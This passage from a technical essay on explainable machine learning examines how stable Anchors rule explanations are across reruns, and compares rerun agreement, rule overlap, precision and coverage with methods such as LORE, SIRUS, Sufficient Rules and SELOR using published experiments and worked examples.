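When the rules differ, they share one condition (income) out of three, so their Jaccard overlap is 1/3. The expected overlap between two reruns is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Each rule covers two of the eight possible applicants, and only the applicant with all three features satisfies both, so the overlap measured on records is again 1/3. The match is a coincidence of the uniform D. In a population where 90% have low debt and, independently, 90% own a home, most high-income people satisfy both rules. The overlap is then 0.81/0.99, or about 0.82, and the expected overlap between two reruns rises to 0.91, even though the rules and the search are unchanged.

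If the search returns one of the two rules 90% of the time, two reruns agree with probability 0.82 and the expected overlap of their conditions is 0.88, but the applicant still has a one in ten chance of getting the other rule.

Ten runs on one instance give only rough estimates. If two rules are equally likely, the true agreement is 1/2, but a five-five split gives an estimate of 0.44 and an eight-two split gives 0.64. A split at least as uneven as eight-two happens about one time in nine. Averaging over many instances reduces this error.

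### Different words, same records

Two rules can have no condition in common and still cover almost the same people. Suppose a census file lists 4,000 married men, and its family role column marks 3,960 of them, and nobody else, as "husband". The rules "husband" and "married AND male" then have a record overlap of 3,960/4,000, or 0.99. They are interchangeable for a user who wants to know whom the rule applies to, but not for an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses sex, because only the second rule has sex as a condition.

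The table compares this pair with some others. The fraud example assumes that 98% of transactions are under $5,000, and the doctorate example assumes that 2% of the people the shorter rule covers have a doctorate.

| Rule from one run | Rule from another run | Overlap of conditions | Overlap of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| husband | married AND male | 0 | 0.99 |
| (empty rule) | transaction under $5,000 | 0 | 0.98 |
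| income above 40 | income above 44 | 0 | 0.93 |
| income high AND debt low | income high AND owner | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| income high AND debt low | income high AND debt low AND doctorate | 2/3 | 0.02 |

The pair in the second row can easily occur, because alibi returns an empty rule for the fraud detector in some runs and may return a nearly empty one in others. Comparing the rules' conditions makes such reruns look completely unstable, although both rules apply to almost every transaction.

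The last row shows the opposite case, which is probably more harmful. It can arise when an unlucky batch of samples makes the search reject a good short rule and add a condition. The two rules look alike, so an analyst who reports only the overlap of conditions would call the pair fairly stable, even though one rule covers fifty times as many people as the other.

### When the instance or the model has changed

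Rules also change for reasons other than random sampling. The instance may differ slightly, as when an applicant corrects her income, or the bank may have retrained the model since the last explanation. Both kinds of change are often called instability. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021), in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, use "stability" to describe whether slightly different training sessions lead to the same rules.

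Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, argue for separating these causes because they call for different responses. If explanations vary because retraining produced a different model, the variation may reflect real differences between the models, and the bank would address it by changing how it trains and selects them. If explanations vary while the model stays fixed, the explanation method may not be suitable at all.

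One pair of explanations can't separate the causes, but repeated runs can. Let p_i be the share of runs that return rule i for the original instance, and q_i the share for the changed instance (or for the same instance with the retrained model). The agreement within each group of runs is Σp_i² and Σq_i², and the agreement between the groups is Σp_i q_i. The gap between them is

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i^2 + \sum_i q_i^2}{2} - \sum_i p_i q_i = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$$

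The right side is zero exactly when each rule appears equally often in both groups, so any gap beyond sampling error comes from the change, not the random seeds.

In the toy model, the applicant with all three features has a neighbor with high income and low debt but no home. The neighbor's only best anchor is "income high AND debt low". Agreement is 1/2 between runs for the first applicant, 1 between runs for the neighbor, and 1/2 across the two applicants. The average agreement within applicants is therefore 0.75, and the gap is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. Someone who ran the search once for each applicant and got two different rules couldn't tell whether the missing home caused the difference, because two runs for the first applicant alone give different rules half the time.

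When Siala and colleagues looked for overlaps, they found anchors for different people that contradicted each other. Reruns can't contradict each other in this way because they all explain the same prediction.

### The noise experiment by Amoukou and Brunel

Amoukou and Brunel (2021, revised 2022) tested the stability of Anchors in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*. They trained random forests on COMPAS (criminal defendants and their risk of re-arrest), NHANESI (a US health survey) and Attrition (employees who may leave a company). They then took 100 test records from each dataset and made 50 copies of each record, adding random noise to the features that was too small to change the predictions. For each record, they counted how many different rules the copies received from Anchors and from their own method, Sufficient Rules, which builds them from the trees of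 a random forest.

| Dataset | Features | Distinct rules, Anchors | Spread printed as "std" | Distinct rules, Sufficient Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 14 | 10 | 76 | 1.5 |
| NHANESI | 17 | 6.83 | 139 | 1.1 |
| Attrition | 27 | 14 | 58 | 1.13 |

This is mainly a test of input stability, but Amoukou and Brunel also ran it with the noise set to zero, which makes it a rerun test. Anchors still returned an average of 7 different rules per record on COMPAS, so most of the variety there occurred without any change in the input. Input-stability tests of a random method should always include a zero-noise run, because without this one a reader would have attributed all ten rules to the noise.

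The printed spreads are too large to be standard deviations. With 50 copies and the original, the number of distinct rules lies between 1 and 51, so its standard deviation can't exceed 25. The values are probably variances, which would make the standard deviations 8.7, 11.8 and 7.6. This would match another table in the paper, where the caption describes the values labeled "std" as variances.

Read this way, the spreads suggest that the averages combine two very different groups of records. On NHANESI, the average of 6.83 and standard deviation of 11.8 would fit if four out of five records each got the same rule on every rerun and the remaining fifth each got about 31 different rules. Many other distributions would also fit, but all of them include some records with very high counts.

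The lengths of the rules are consistent with this. Of 991 Anchors rules on NHANESI, 704 had a single condition and 89 had four or more, with a maximum of 16. A search that adds ten or more conditions, several of them barely relevant, can produce a different combination each time, while a search that needs only one has few ways to vary. I expect the 89 rules with four or more conditions to account for much of the instability, though the counts alone don't prove it.

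The comparison has several limitations. Amoukou and Brunel were testing a competitor of their own method, and they used random forests, which suit their method because it works with a forest's trees. Counting distinct rules is also the strictest of the measures, since it counts rules as different even when only their cut points vary slightly. Seven rules per record could mean seven unrelated explanations or one main explanation with small variations in the cut points. The noise is also hard to interpret, because its variance of 0.1, or standard deviation of about 0.3, is negligible for an age in years but large for a yes/no feature coded as 0 and 1.

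Still, with zero noise, reruns on the same record and model gave seven different rules on average, and none of these objections would reduce that number to one.

An artificial dataset in the same paper shows how the conditions can change. Two features place each point on one of two interlocking half-moons, which determine its label. Another 100 features are random, and only one of them matters, flipping the label when it is positive. Two or three conditions should therefore be enough for most points, but the Anchors rules had ten on average, and 48% of the features they used were irrelevant. Amoukou and Brunel print the rules for two neighboring points. Each rule has five conditions, and five of the ten conditions use irrelevant features. The rules share one of nine distinct conditions, an overlap of 0.11, and two of eight distinct features, an overlap of 0.25.

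They present this as instability and add that Anchors is very sensitive to the random seed. The printed pair is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two points count as neighbors if their half-moon coordinates differ by at most 0.05, regardless of how much their other 100 features differ. One rule requires a very low value for feature 32, and the other requires one for feature 45. If each point satisfies only its own condition, part of the difference between the rules was unavoidable.

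### Other measurements of Anchors

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* gives a cleaner measure of stability across reruns. It introduces LORE, which generates samples around the instance with a genetic algorithm, fits a small decision tree to them and reads a rule off the tree. The experiment ran LORE and Anchors ten times each on every instance and computed the Jaccard overlap of the features in the rules, ignoring cut points. Anchors used a precision threshold of 0.95.

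| Model | Dataset | Anchors | LORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | German Credit | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Neural network | COMPAS | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Neural network | Census | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Support vector machine | German Credit | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| Support vector machine | COMPAS | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Support vector machine | Census | 0.67 | 0.87 |

An overlap of 0.32 is roughly that of two four-feature rules that share two features. The standard deviations are between 0.12 and 0.21, so the difference of 0.01 for the support vector machine on COMPAS is too small to be meaningful, but the gap on German Credit is far too large to dismiss. The developers of a rival method again ran the comparison, but LORE also involves randomness, so it had no built-in advantage on reruns.

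The two papers' results could well describe the same behavior, in which reruns keep most of the features and change the details. Seven distinct rules per record on COMPAS sounds much worse than an overlap of 0.70 to 0.79 on data from the same source, but the two measures treat differences between rules differently. The overlap ignores cut points and gives credit for partial matches, whereas the count treats rules as distinct even if they differ only in a cut point or share some of their features. The models and the selected features also differed.

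Some of any overlap is also due to chance. Hwang and colleagues compare their SHAP results with random baselines for this reason, and the same can be done for rules. If two rules each pick three features at random, their expected overlap is 0.26 when there are 8 features to choose from, as in the COMPAS data used for LORE, but only 0.09 when there are 20, as in German Credit. Longer rules overlap more by chance, with an expected overlap of 0.47 for five random features out of 8. Some of the apparent advantage of COMPAS over German Credit may come from its having fewer features.

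*Interpretable Regional Descriptors* used Anchors as the baseline in its rerun test, with a precision threshold of 1 and 20 bins per numeric feature. The clearest stability finding was for a different method, PRIM, which trims a large box step by step. It chooses at random between equally good cuts, which was enough to make it unstable. Correcting each finished box with newly drawn samples improved coverage and precision for all the methods, including Anchors, but made the results less repeatable.

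Independent measurements of Anchors are scarce. All three of these papers introduce or adapt other methods and include Anchors for comparison, and there seems to be no dedicated rerun study of Anchors from 2025 or 2026. Recent work by Hwang and colleagues covers only SHAP. In one of their examples, a model confidently rejects a loan applicant from the German Credit data. Two SHAP runs on the same model and applicant give top three features with no overlap. In one run they are savings, employment history and credit duration, and in the other they are the checking account, existing credit lines and credit history.

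They also found that measures based on the size of the SHAP values often made the explanations look stable when the order of the top features was not. Earlier researchers had found similar variation in LIME, and proposed drawing more samples or averaging over many runs. These results show that anchors aren't the only explanations that vary between reruns, but they don't show which method is more stable. A ranking of all features and a rule with two conditions have no common scale, and nobody appears to have compared reruns of the three methods using a measure that is fair to each.

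SHAP and Anchors reruns can vary for different reasons. Exact SHAP values are unique for a given model, instance and set of background records, so reruns that use the same background records differ only because of estimation error, which more samples reduce. When two anchors tie, however, both are correct, and more samples won't break the tie.

Hwang and colleagues found that SHAP explanations varied even for high-confidence predictions. High confidence may make anchors less stable, because many short rules then meet the precision threshold, as in the review experiments by Lopardo and colleagues. A rerun test limited to borderline cases could therefore miss some of the least stable rules.

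## Balancing fidelity, coverage and stability

Several rules may reach the precision threshold τ, so high fidelity alone doesn't determine which one the user sees. The search should return the rule with the largest coverage, but its estimates of precision and coverage change with each new set of samples. When two anchors have nearly the same coverage, which one it returns depends on chance.

The toy loan model shows how ties in coverage appear and disappear as τ rises. The table is for the applicant with high income, low debt and a home. It assumes that the search finds every rule whose precision meets τ and picks at random among those with the highest coverage.

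| Threshold τ | Widest rules that pass | Their precision | Coverage | Chance that two reruns agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | (empty rule) | 3/8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.45 | income high; debt low; owner | 3/4, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.70 | income high | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0.95 | income high AND debt low; income high AND owner | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Raising τ from 0.45 to 0.70 eliminates "debt low" and "owner" and leaves a single widest rule, so fidelity and stability both improve. Raising it to 0.95 also eliminates "income high". Precision then rises from 0.75 to 1, but two rules tie for widest, and agreement between reruns falls to 1/2. A stricter threshold can therefore make reruns more or less alike, depending on which rules remain.

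Stability is easy to achieve on its own. Neither the full three-condition rule nor the empty rule ever changes, but the full rule has precision 1 and covers only one case in eight, while the empty rule covers every case with precision 3/8. *SIRUS* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about whole models, noting that a model that predicts the average for every input is simple and stable but in most cases useless. Stability conflicts with the other goals only when the user wants a precise rule that also covers as many cases as possible.

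### Two rules with nearly equal coverage

Near-ties cause almost as much trouble as exact ties. Suppose two anchors for a census record have true coverages of 0.107 and 0.103, and 1% of all samples satisfy both. The search estimates the two coverages from the same N samples. A sample that satisfies only the wider rule (9.7% of samples) counts in its favor, a sample that satisfies only the narrower rule (9.3%) counts against it, and the rest make no difference. The chance that the narrower rule comes out ahead is about

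$$P(\text{reversal}) \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.004\,\sqrt{N}}{\sqrt{0.097 + 0.093}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Coverage samples N | Runs in which the order reverses | Chance that two reruns agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39% | 53% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 71% |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | 99.6% |

With 1,000 samples, pairs of reruns agree little more than half the time. With the 10,000 that Seldon's library draws, nearly 30% of pairs still disagree.

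The overlap between the rules matters as much as the gap in coverage. If 10% of all samples satisfied both rules instead of 1%, only 1% would satisfy exactly one of them, and 1,000 samples would reverse the order in about 10% of runs instead of 39%. With the same gap in coverage, rules that cover nearly the same people are therefore easier to rank. Near-ties flip most often between rules that apply to different people, which is also where a switch matters most to anyone who uses the rule to predict other cases.

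### What the tolerance and the beam width add

The calculation assumes that both rules reach the final comparison in every run, but noise also affects the earlier rounds. In each round, the search may keep any candidate whose precision is within the tolerance ε of the best. Suppose two candidates have true precisions of 0.76 and 0.74. The search stops sampling them once their confidence intervals overlap by no more than ε. If p is their typical precision and g the gap between them, each candidate has by then received about

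$$n \approx \frac{8\beta\, p(1-p)}{(\varepsilon + g)^2}$$

samples, where β is the number that sets the width of the intervals. With β = 15, a typical value in the early rounds, this gives:

| Tolerance ε | Samples per candidate | Chance that the worse candidate is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (alibi, function for tables) | 780 | 18% |
| 0.10 (2018 paper) | 1,560 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 4,600 | 1.3% |
| 0.02 | 14,000 | below 0.01% |

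The tolerance allows the search to choose the worse candidate. Because the search never removes a condition, this choice can affect the whole rule. With a beam width of 1, a run that starts with "married" may end with a different rule from one that starts with "college degree".

A wider beam makes the first choice less important, since the search keeps and extends both candidates. But noise can still affect which candidates stay in the beam, for example by swapping the tenth and eleventh in a beam of ten. It can also affect the final comparison of coverages, which now includes more anchors. If m of them have practically equal coverage, two reruns will pick the same one with a probability of only about 1/m. A wider beam should therefore find rules with larger coverage, but not necessarily the same rule each time.

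Certification also adds noise, because a rule with precision close to the threshold τ passes in some runs and fails in others. A higher threshold tends to produce longer rules, and each extra condition is another place where two runs can differ. If two runs agree on each condition with probability 0.9, independently of the others, they agree on a two-condition rule 81% of the time and on a six-condition rule 53% of the time.

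### What it costs to make reruns agree

A fixed random seed makes every rerun identical without extra computation, so a bank that stores the seed can reproduce the explanation it sent to an applicant. With MAnchors, the bank would also have to save the method's memory. But the applicant doesn't see the rules that other seeds would produce, and the bank could try seeds until it gets a rule it likes. If a rule turns up in one run out of ten, the bank has a 90% chance of getting it at least once in 22 runs. The bank can prevent such selection by deriving the seed from something it doesn't control, such as the application number.

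Drawing more samples reduces the noise. Coverage samples require no model queries, so going from 10,000 to 100,000 would nearly eliminate the reversals in the census example with little extra computation. If these samples are rows of a fixed table, the software could count every row and have no sampling error in coverage. Precision samples do require model queries, and reducing ε from 0.15 to 0.05 takes about six times as many for the pair of candidates above. With Llama 3, an explanation took more than eight minutes at the settings Yu and colleagues used, so six times as many queries would take most of an hour.

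More samples can't break an exact tie, but the analyst can specify in advance which rule to return, for example by listing the features in order of preference. A lender might put debt before home ownership because an applicant can change her debt more easily. In the toy model, every run then returns "income high AND debt low", with no loss of precision or coverage. To handle near-ties, the analyst also has to decide how close two coverages must be to count as tied. With a margin of 0.02 and 10,000 samples, the software would treat the coverages 0.107 and 0.103 as tied in almost every run and apply the preference order. This can lower coverage by up to about 0.02. If the true gap is exactly 0.02 and the preferred rule is the narrower one, about half the runs will still return the other rule.

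A preference order also hides the losing rule as thoroughly as a fixed seed does. Showing every anchor that needs all of its conditions would avoid this. The toy applicant has two such anchors. Together they fully describe the model's approvals, which go to people with high income who have low debt or own a home. Either rule alone would leave out some of those approvals.

Most models won't reduce to two short rules. A record with 12 conditions can have up to 924 anchors, none of which contains another. Amoukou and Brunel give a less extreme example from LUCAS, an artificial dataset about lung cancer with 12 yes/no variables. For one person with a positive label, they list five sets of features, including "smoking and coughing" and "coughing and allergy", each of which is enough to keep the label with a probability of at least 0.90. They argue that a single set gives the user too little information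 and that the whole collection is too complex to interpret.

Their solution is to report the fraction of sets in the collection that contain each feature. Coughing is in four of the five sets, so it scores 0.8. Smoking, fatigue and yellow fingers each score 0.4, and allergy and attention disorder each score 0.2. A feature that scores 1 is in every set, so the prediction can't be guaranteed without it. In the toy model, income scores 1, and low debt and home ownership each score 0.5.

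An analyst can compute similar scores from repeated runs of Anchors, but these measure how often the search returns each feature. If the search happens to return the debt rule in 90% of runs, debt scores 0.9 and the home 0.1, although the two rules are equally good. Both kinds of score are feature attributions, so they omit which conditions belong together and which cases those conditions cover. That information was the reason for using a rule instead of LIME.

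### Coarser features

Merging bins or grouping features leaves fewer rules to choose from, but results from SIRUS give some evidence that this can have little effect on accuracy. SIRUS builds a short list of rules from a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The trees can split a numeric feature only at about ten quantiles, much like the percentile cuts in Seldon's software. Bénard and colleagues call this restriction critical for stability and report that it hardly affects accuracy unless the number of quantiles is too small. Anchors may lose more from such restrictions, since a single rule has to reach τ by itself. In the earlier income example, the best rule available with quartile cuts had a precision of 0.80.

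Ramon and colleagues group features instead of bins. Their data record behavior, such as which of 5,357 Facebook pages a person has liked. Few people have liked any one page, so a single page provides little information. They combine related pages into groups, which they call metafeatures, and fit a small decision tree to the predictions of a logistic regression that still uses the individual pages. The tree's rules are global explanations, so fidelity here means the tree's agreement with the model on test cases. To measure stability, they drew ten random samples of the training data, fitted a tree to each, and computed the Jaccard overlap of the features the trees used.

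Grouping improved fidelity on eight of nine datasets, with an average gain of 6 percentage points across all nine. It made no clear difference to stability, which improved on five of the eight datasets where fidelity rose and got worse on the other three, as well as on the one dataset where fidelity fell.

The number of groups had a larger effect. The table shows three of the datasets, all with the task of predicting a person's gender. "SVD" marks a second grouping technique.

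| Dataset | Features available to the rules | Fidelity | Overlap of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movielens, 943 users | 1,682 films | 72.4% | 5.9% |
| | 100 groups | 75.3% | 5.5% |
| | 10 groups (SVD) | 72.5% | 65.4% |
| Movielens, 6,040 users | 3,883 films | 75.5% | 8.5% |
| | 10 groups | 78.9% | 75.2% |
| Facebook | 5,357 pages | 75.1% | 11.7% |
| | 70 groups | 81.7% | 18.8% |
| | 10 groups (SVD) | 78.3% | 65.3% |

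Ramon and colleagues conclude that fidelity and stability trade off against each other. More groups generally raise fidelity, up to a point, but lower stability. The Facebook results fit this pattern, since going from 70 groups to 10 lowers fidelity by 3.4 points and raises overlap by 46 points. On the larger Movielens dataset, however, ten groups score better than the individual films on both fidelity and stability.

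Much of the high overlap may come from chance. A tree of depth five has room for up to 31 splits, so it can use most of the ten available groups. Two trees that each pick eight of ten groups at random have an expected overlap of 0.67, about the value for ten groups on Facebook. Coarse features do produce rules that use similar groups, but this is less impressive when there are only ten to choose from.

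Grouping also makes each condition vaguer. A rule about a group of Facebook pages doesn't show which pages mattered, and the model never used the groups. Ramon and colleagues assume that people can understand groups that an algorithm formed, but they didn't test this assumption.

### Keeping what recurs

An analyst can run the search several times and take the most frequent rule. If a single run returns rule A 70% of the time and rule B 30% of the time, two runs agree 58% of the time. A majority vote over 11 runs picks A about 92% of the time, and two such votes agree 86% of the time. Voting this way takes eleven times as many queries, and it doesn't make agreement more likely if A and B are equally likely.

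SIRUS applies this idea to the trees in its forest. Each branch of a tree is a rule, and SIRUS keeps the rules that occur in the most trees. On data on 887 Titanic passengers, it produced seven rules. One puts the survival rate at 95% for women in first or second class and at 25% for everyone else. When Bénard and colleagues ran a ten-fold cross-validation, which rebuilds the list on ten slightly different parts of the data, any two lists shared five or six rules on average. They measured error as one minus the area under the ROC curve, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The error was 0.17 for SIRUS and 0.13 for an ordinary random forest.

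They also report that two earlier methods, RuleFit and Node harvest, produce quite different rule lists when rerun on the same data, because their trees are random. SIRUS avoids this by growing enough trees for the rule frequencies to settle. A later version for numeric predictions, described in *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (2020), is about as accurate as the leading rule methods and gives shorter and much more stable lists.

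SIRUS can't replace Anchors, because its list of rules is itself the model and doesn't explain another model's predictions. Its 0.04 of extra error comes from using a simple model and doesn't measure fidelity to an existing classifier. Its method of ranking rules by how often they recur can still be applied to Anchors.

*Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2022) revises LORE to explain each prediction using several sets of samples instead of one. The revised method learns a decision tree from each set, merges the trees, and takes the rule from the merged tree. An unusual set of samples then affects only one of the original trees, but the model has to label every set.

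The original LORE was already more stable than Anchors across repeated runs. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* reports that LORE's rules also had consistently larger coverage, with precision very similar to that of Anchors. In that comparison, stability didn't come at the expense of fidelity or coverage. However, precision was measured on generated samples and might have been different on held-out records.

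The drawback may be longer rules. *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023), which introduces a competing method, argues that LORE's rules tend to be overcomplicated and inconsistent with SHAP values, and attributes this to the greedy growth of decision trees. Needless conditions reduce a rule's coverage, but disagreement with SHAP doesn't make a rule unfaithful, because rules and SHAP values explain different things.

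Recurring conditions can also come from anchors for different instances. Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson (2022), in *Assessing Explanation Quality by Venn Prediction*, collected the conditions from many anchors and searched for combinations that often occur together with the same prediction. They then checked both these new rules and the original anchors on held-out records. If n records satisfy a rule and the model gives m of them the predicted label, the interval for the rule's fidelity is

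$$\left[\frac{m}{n+1},\ \frac{m+1}{n+1}\right]$$

The interval narrows as the number of records grows. A rule that matches on 20 of 20 records gets an interval of 0.95 to 1, and one that matches on 100 of 100 gets 0.99 to 1.

Across 12 datasets, with an Anchors threshold of 0.9, the recombined rules had significantly higher lower bounds than Anchors for the records that both methods covered. When Alkhatib and colleagues gave a score of zero to each record that a method didn't cover, Anchors scored significantly higher. The recombined rules were more faithful where they applied, but they left more records without a rule. This shows a conflict between fidelity and coverage, but the experiment didn't test stability because it didn't include reruns.

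### Sufficient Rules

Amoukou and Brunel's method, Sufficient Rules, removes most of the randomness by replacing the sampled search with a calculation. It starts by choosing features, without yet setting any cut points. For a set of features S, it estimates the probability that the prediction stays the same when the features in S keep the instance's values and the others vary as they do in real data:

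$$\mathrm{SDP}_S(x) = P\big(f(X) = f(x) \mid X_S = x_S\big)$$

The method looks for the smallest set of features whose same decision probability (SDP) reaches a threshold π. Amoukou and Brunel suggest a threshold of 0.9. To keep the number of sets manageable, the method considers only the ten features that a random forest uses most, which leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets.

The method also uses the forest to estimate the SDP of a set S. It sends the instance down each tree. At a split on a feature in S, the instance follows the branch that matches its value. At any other split, it goes down both branches, so it ends up in several leaves of each tree. The method then takes the training records that fall in those leaves in every tree. In simplified form, the SDP is the fraction of these records that have the instance's label.

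The last step turns the chosen features into a rule. The forest has already divided the space into boxes, so the method starts with the box that contains the instance and merges neighboring boxes with it as long as the SDP stays above π in each. This is stricter than the standard for an anchor, because every combination of values inside the rule has to meet the threshold, not just the average. In the income example, "income above 37" is an anchor at τ = 0.95 even though the model rejects everyone who earns between 37 and 40, whereas a Sufficient Rule would need a lower bound of 40.

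Once the forest is fixed, the calculation draws no new samples, so sampling noise cannot change the rule. If several smallest sets qualify, the method can list them all. In the half-moon dataset, the two neighboring points that received very different anchors had the same two Sufficient Rules. Across this dataset, Sufficient Rules had two conditions on average and 3% of their features were irrelevant, both far below the figures for Anchors. They also included all the relevant features, compared with 80% for Anchors.

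Amoukou and Brunel compared the two methods on held-out records from their three real datasets. A rule's correctness is the share of records satisfying it that have the same output as the instance it explains.

| Dataset | Method | Correctness | Coverage | Average number of conditions | Longest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Sufficient Rules | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1.6 | 7 |
| COMPAS | Anchors | 0.92 | 0.23 | 1.83 | 11 |
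| NHANESI | Sufficient Rules | 0.97 | 0.41 | 1.3 | 7 |
| NHANESI | Anchors | 0.96 | 0.31 | 1.8 | 16 |
| Attrition | Sufficient Rules | 0.95 | 0.76 | 1.15 | 9 |
| Attrition | Anchors | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 21 |

They write that their method consistently outperforms Anchors on all datasets, but this overstates the result for Attrition, where the two methods have equal correctness and the average anchor is shorter. The average anchor there has less than one condition, so at least 18% of the anchors were empty rules, probably because most employees in the data stay with the company. Empty rules cover everyone, so they also raise the average coverage of Anchors, making it a poor indication of how much its other rules cover.

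On COMPAS and NHANESI, Sufficient Rules were more accurate and shorter than Anchors, covered more cases, and were much more stable in the noise test. One method did better on every measure, so these results do not fit a strict trade-off between fidelity, coverage and stability.

The comparison gives Sufficient Rules an advantage, because the method did its calculations with the same random forest it was explaining. To explain a neural network, an analyst would first have to train a forest to imitate it. Training a forest is random, so a second forest could give a different rule, and the rule may be unfaithful wherever the forest disagrees with the network. Even in their half-moon example, Amoukou and Brunel note that one rule's boundary is slightly misplaced, which they attribute to errors in the forest.

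The limit of ten features is another drawback. Amoukou and Brunel always found a set that reached 0.9 on their real datasets, but a prediction that depends on many features, as in text, might have no such set. They recommend the method mainly for tabular data.

### A model that predicts through rules

*Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2022) introduces SELOR, a method that builds the rule into the model, so no separate explainer has to search for one afterwards. SELOR replaces the last layer of a neural network with a rule generator. For each input, the network first produces a rule of up to four conditions, such as "awesome AND tasty", and then predicts the label from the rule alone.

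SELOR also has no pass mark. During training, the network learns to choose rules with a high confidence score. With two classes, if n training examples satisfy a rule and m of them have the predicted label, the score is

$$\frac{m + \gamma}{n + 2\gamma}$$

where γ is a positive number that the method learns from the data. With γ = 1, a rule that is right in 4 of 4 cases scores 0.83, and one that is right in 95 of 100 scores 0.94. The formula thus penalizes rules that rest on few examples. A threshold puts all the rules above it on an equal footing, whereas a score ranks them, so exact ties are rare. Lee and colleagues give this as the reason why SELOR usually arrives at the same rule.

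When SELOR was trained with five different random seeds on Yelp business reviews, an average of 71.27% of the rules were identical across seeds, and 90.04% of the conditions were shared. The share of identical rules is lower because a single different condition makes the whole rule count as different. For example, if a rule had four conditions and each matched independently with probability 0.90, the whole rule would match about 66% of the time.

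These numbers aren't comparable with results from rerunning Anchors, because each seed produces a new model. For a trained model, SELOR picks the conditions with the largest weights in turn, so rerunning it should give the same rule every time. Comparing rules across seeds is a harder test, and most rules still stayed the same.

SELOR was almost as accurate as the same networks without rules, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 77.97% against 77.98%, averaged over three datasets. On Yelp, SELOR took 0.055 seconds to produce an explanation and Anchors took 2,854 seconds, but SELOR first needs about 35 minutes of one-time preparation for the dataset, plus the time to train the model.

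The main drawback is having to retrain the model, which an outside auditor or a customer can't do. Coverage is also small. The rule "awesome AND tasty" applies to 0.37% of the reviews. The confidence score compares the rule with the true labels, not with the model's predictions, so it isn't the same as precision. For another review containing both words, the network may choose a different rule and predict a different label. So although the rule determines the prediction for its own review, it gives a weaker guarantee about other reviews than an anchor does.

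### Is the trade-off inherent?

Getting the same rule on every rerun does not require giving up precision or coverage. The model, the instance, the bins and the perturbation distribution D determine the set of anchors and the largest coverage among them. A search that always found the anchor with the largest coverage, and broke ties in a fixed order, would return the same rule every time. Reruns of Anchors differ because the search estimates precision and coverage from samples and examines only some of the possible rules.

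The experiments mostly support this. Sufficient Rules and LORE were more stable than Anchors at similar or better precision and coverage, though each was tested by its own developers. Koriche and Bounia's algorithm for global explanations was also both more repeatable than a greedy search and better at finding the best explanation. The main contrary result is in *Interpretable Regional Descriptors*, where correcting finished boxes with new samples improved precision and coverage but made reruns less alike. Each correction introduced fresh random samples, so the loss of stability may be due more to that procedure than to the boxes' greater accuracy.

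A stable search does require computation. Finding the best rule exactly is NP-hard for many models, and every shortcut brings back some risk of missing that rule or some dependence on chance. Sufficient Rules reduces the computation by looking at ten features, and SELOR does so by training the model to produce rules. If a model is slow to query and can't be changed, the user may have to choose between waiting longer and accepting a rule that could have been different.

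Input stability can conflict with precision, because the model may require different rules for different applicants. In the toy model, "income high" is the only condition that all approved applicants satisfy, so a single rule for all of them can't have a precision above 0.75.

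## Showing IF-THEN rules to people without technical training

A rule can be faithful to the model and stable across reruns but still mislead its reader. Researchers who study how people use explanations measure which explanation people prefer, whether they understand it, whether it helps them predict the model's behavior, and how much they trust the model afterwards. Rules do well on some of these measures and badly on others.

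### Why rules might suit ordinary readers

One proposed advantage of rules is that they need no arithmetic. An applicant using the linear formula for the toy loan model has to add up several weights and compare the sum with a cutoff, whereas the rule "income high AND debt low" only requires her to check two facts about herself.

A rule also makes clear which cases it covers, since anyone can check whether a case meets its conditions. With LIME, users have to judge whether another case is close enough to the one explained for the explanation to apply, and Ribeiro and colleagues doubt that people can do this reliably.

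Rules look like the reasons and policies people meet every day, such as "if you are over 65 and live in the city, you travel free". Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred rules to the alternatives, trusted them more and understood them better. This familiarity has a drawback, because a travel policy usually lists every way to qualify, whereas an anchor gives only one sufficient condition.

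All three advantages depend on the rule being short. The nine-condition census rule needs no arithmetic, but few people could keep it in mind while looking at someone else's record.

### The 2018 user study

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. They chose these students for their familiarity with terms such as "model" and "prediction", so the results may not apply to people without that training.

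For the census and re-arrest data, each student looked at ten predictions without explanations and then predicted the model's output for ten new people. The student predicted ten more after seeing one explanation and another ten after seeing a second. Students who got LIME for one dataset got anchors for the other. A separate task used a model that answers questions about a photograph, with two photographs and 20 questions before and after the explanations. The researchers asked students to predict only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Precision here is the share of a student's predictions that matched the model's.

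| Task | Precision (%): none / LIME / anchor | Questions answered (%): none / LIME / anchor | Seconds per prediction: none / LIME / anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, one explanation | 54.8 / 68.3 / 100.0 | 79.6 / 89.2 / 43.1 | 29.8 / 28.5 / 13.0 |
| Re-arrest, one explanation | 83.1 / 98.1 / 97.8 | 63.5 / 55.4 / 24.6 | 35.7 / 24.6 / 14.4 |
| First photograph | 61.5 / 57.5 / 93.0 | 39.8 / 71.5 / 31.9 | 18.7 / 8.6 / 5.4 |
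| Second photograph | 68.4 / 76.3 / 98.9 | 30.8 / 54.2 / 27.3 | 13.9 / 11.1 / 3.7 |
| Census, two explanations | – / 89.9 / 87.4 | – / 78.5 / 62.3 | – / 37.8 / 10.5 |
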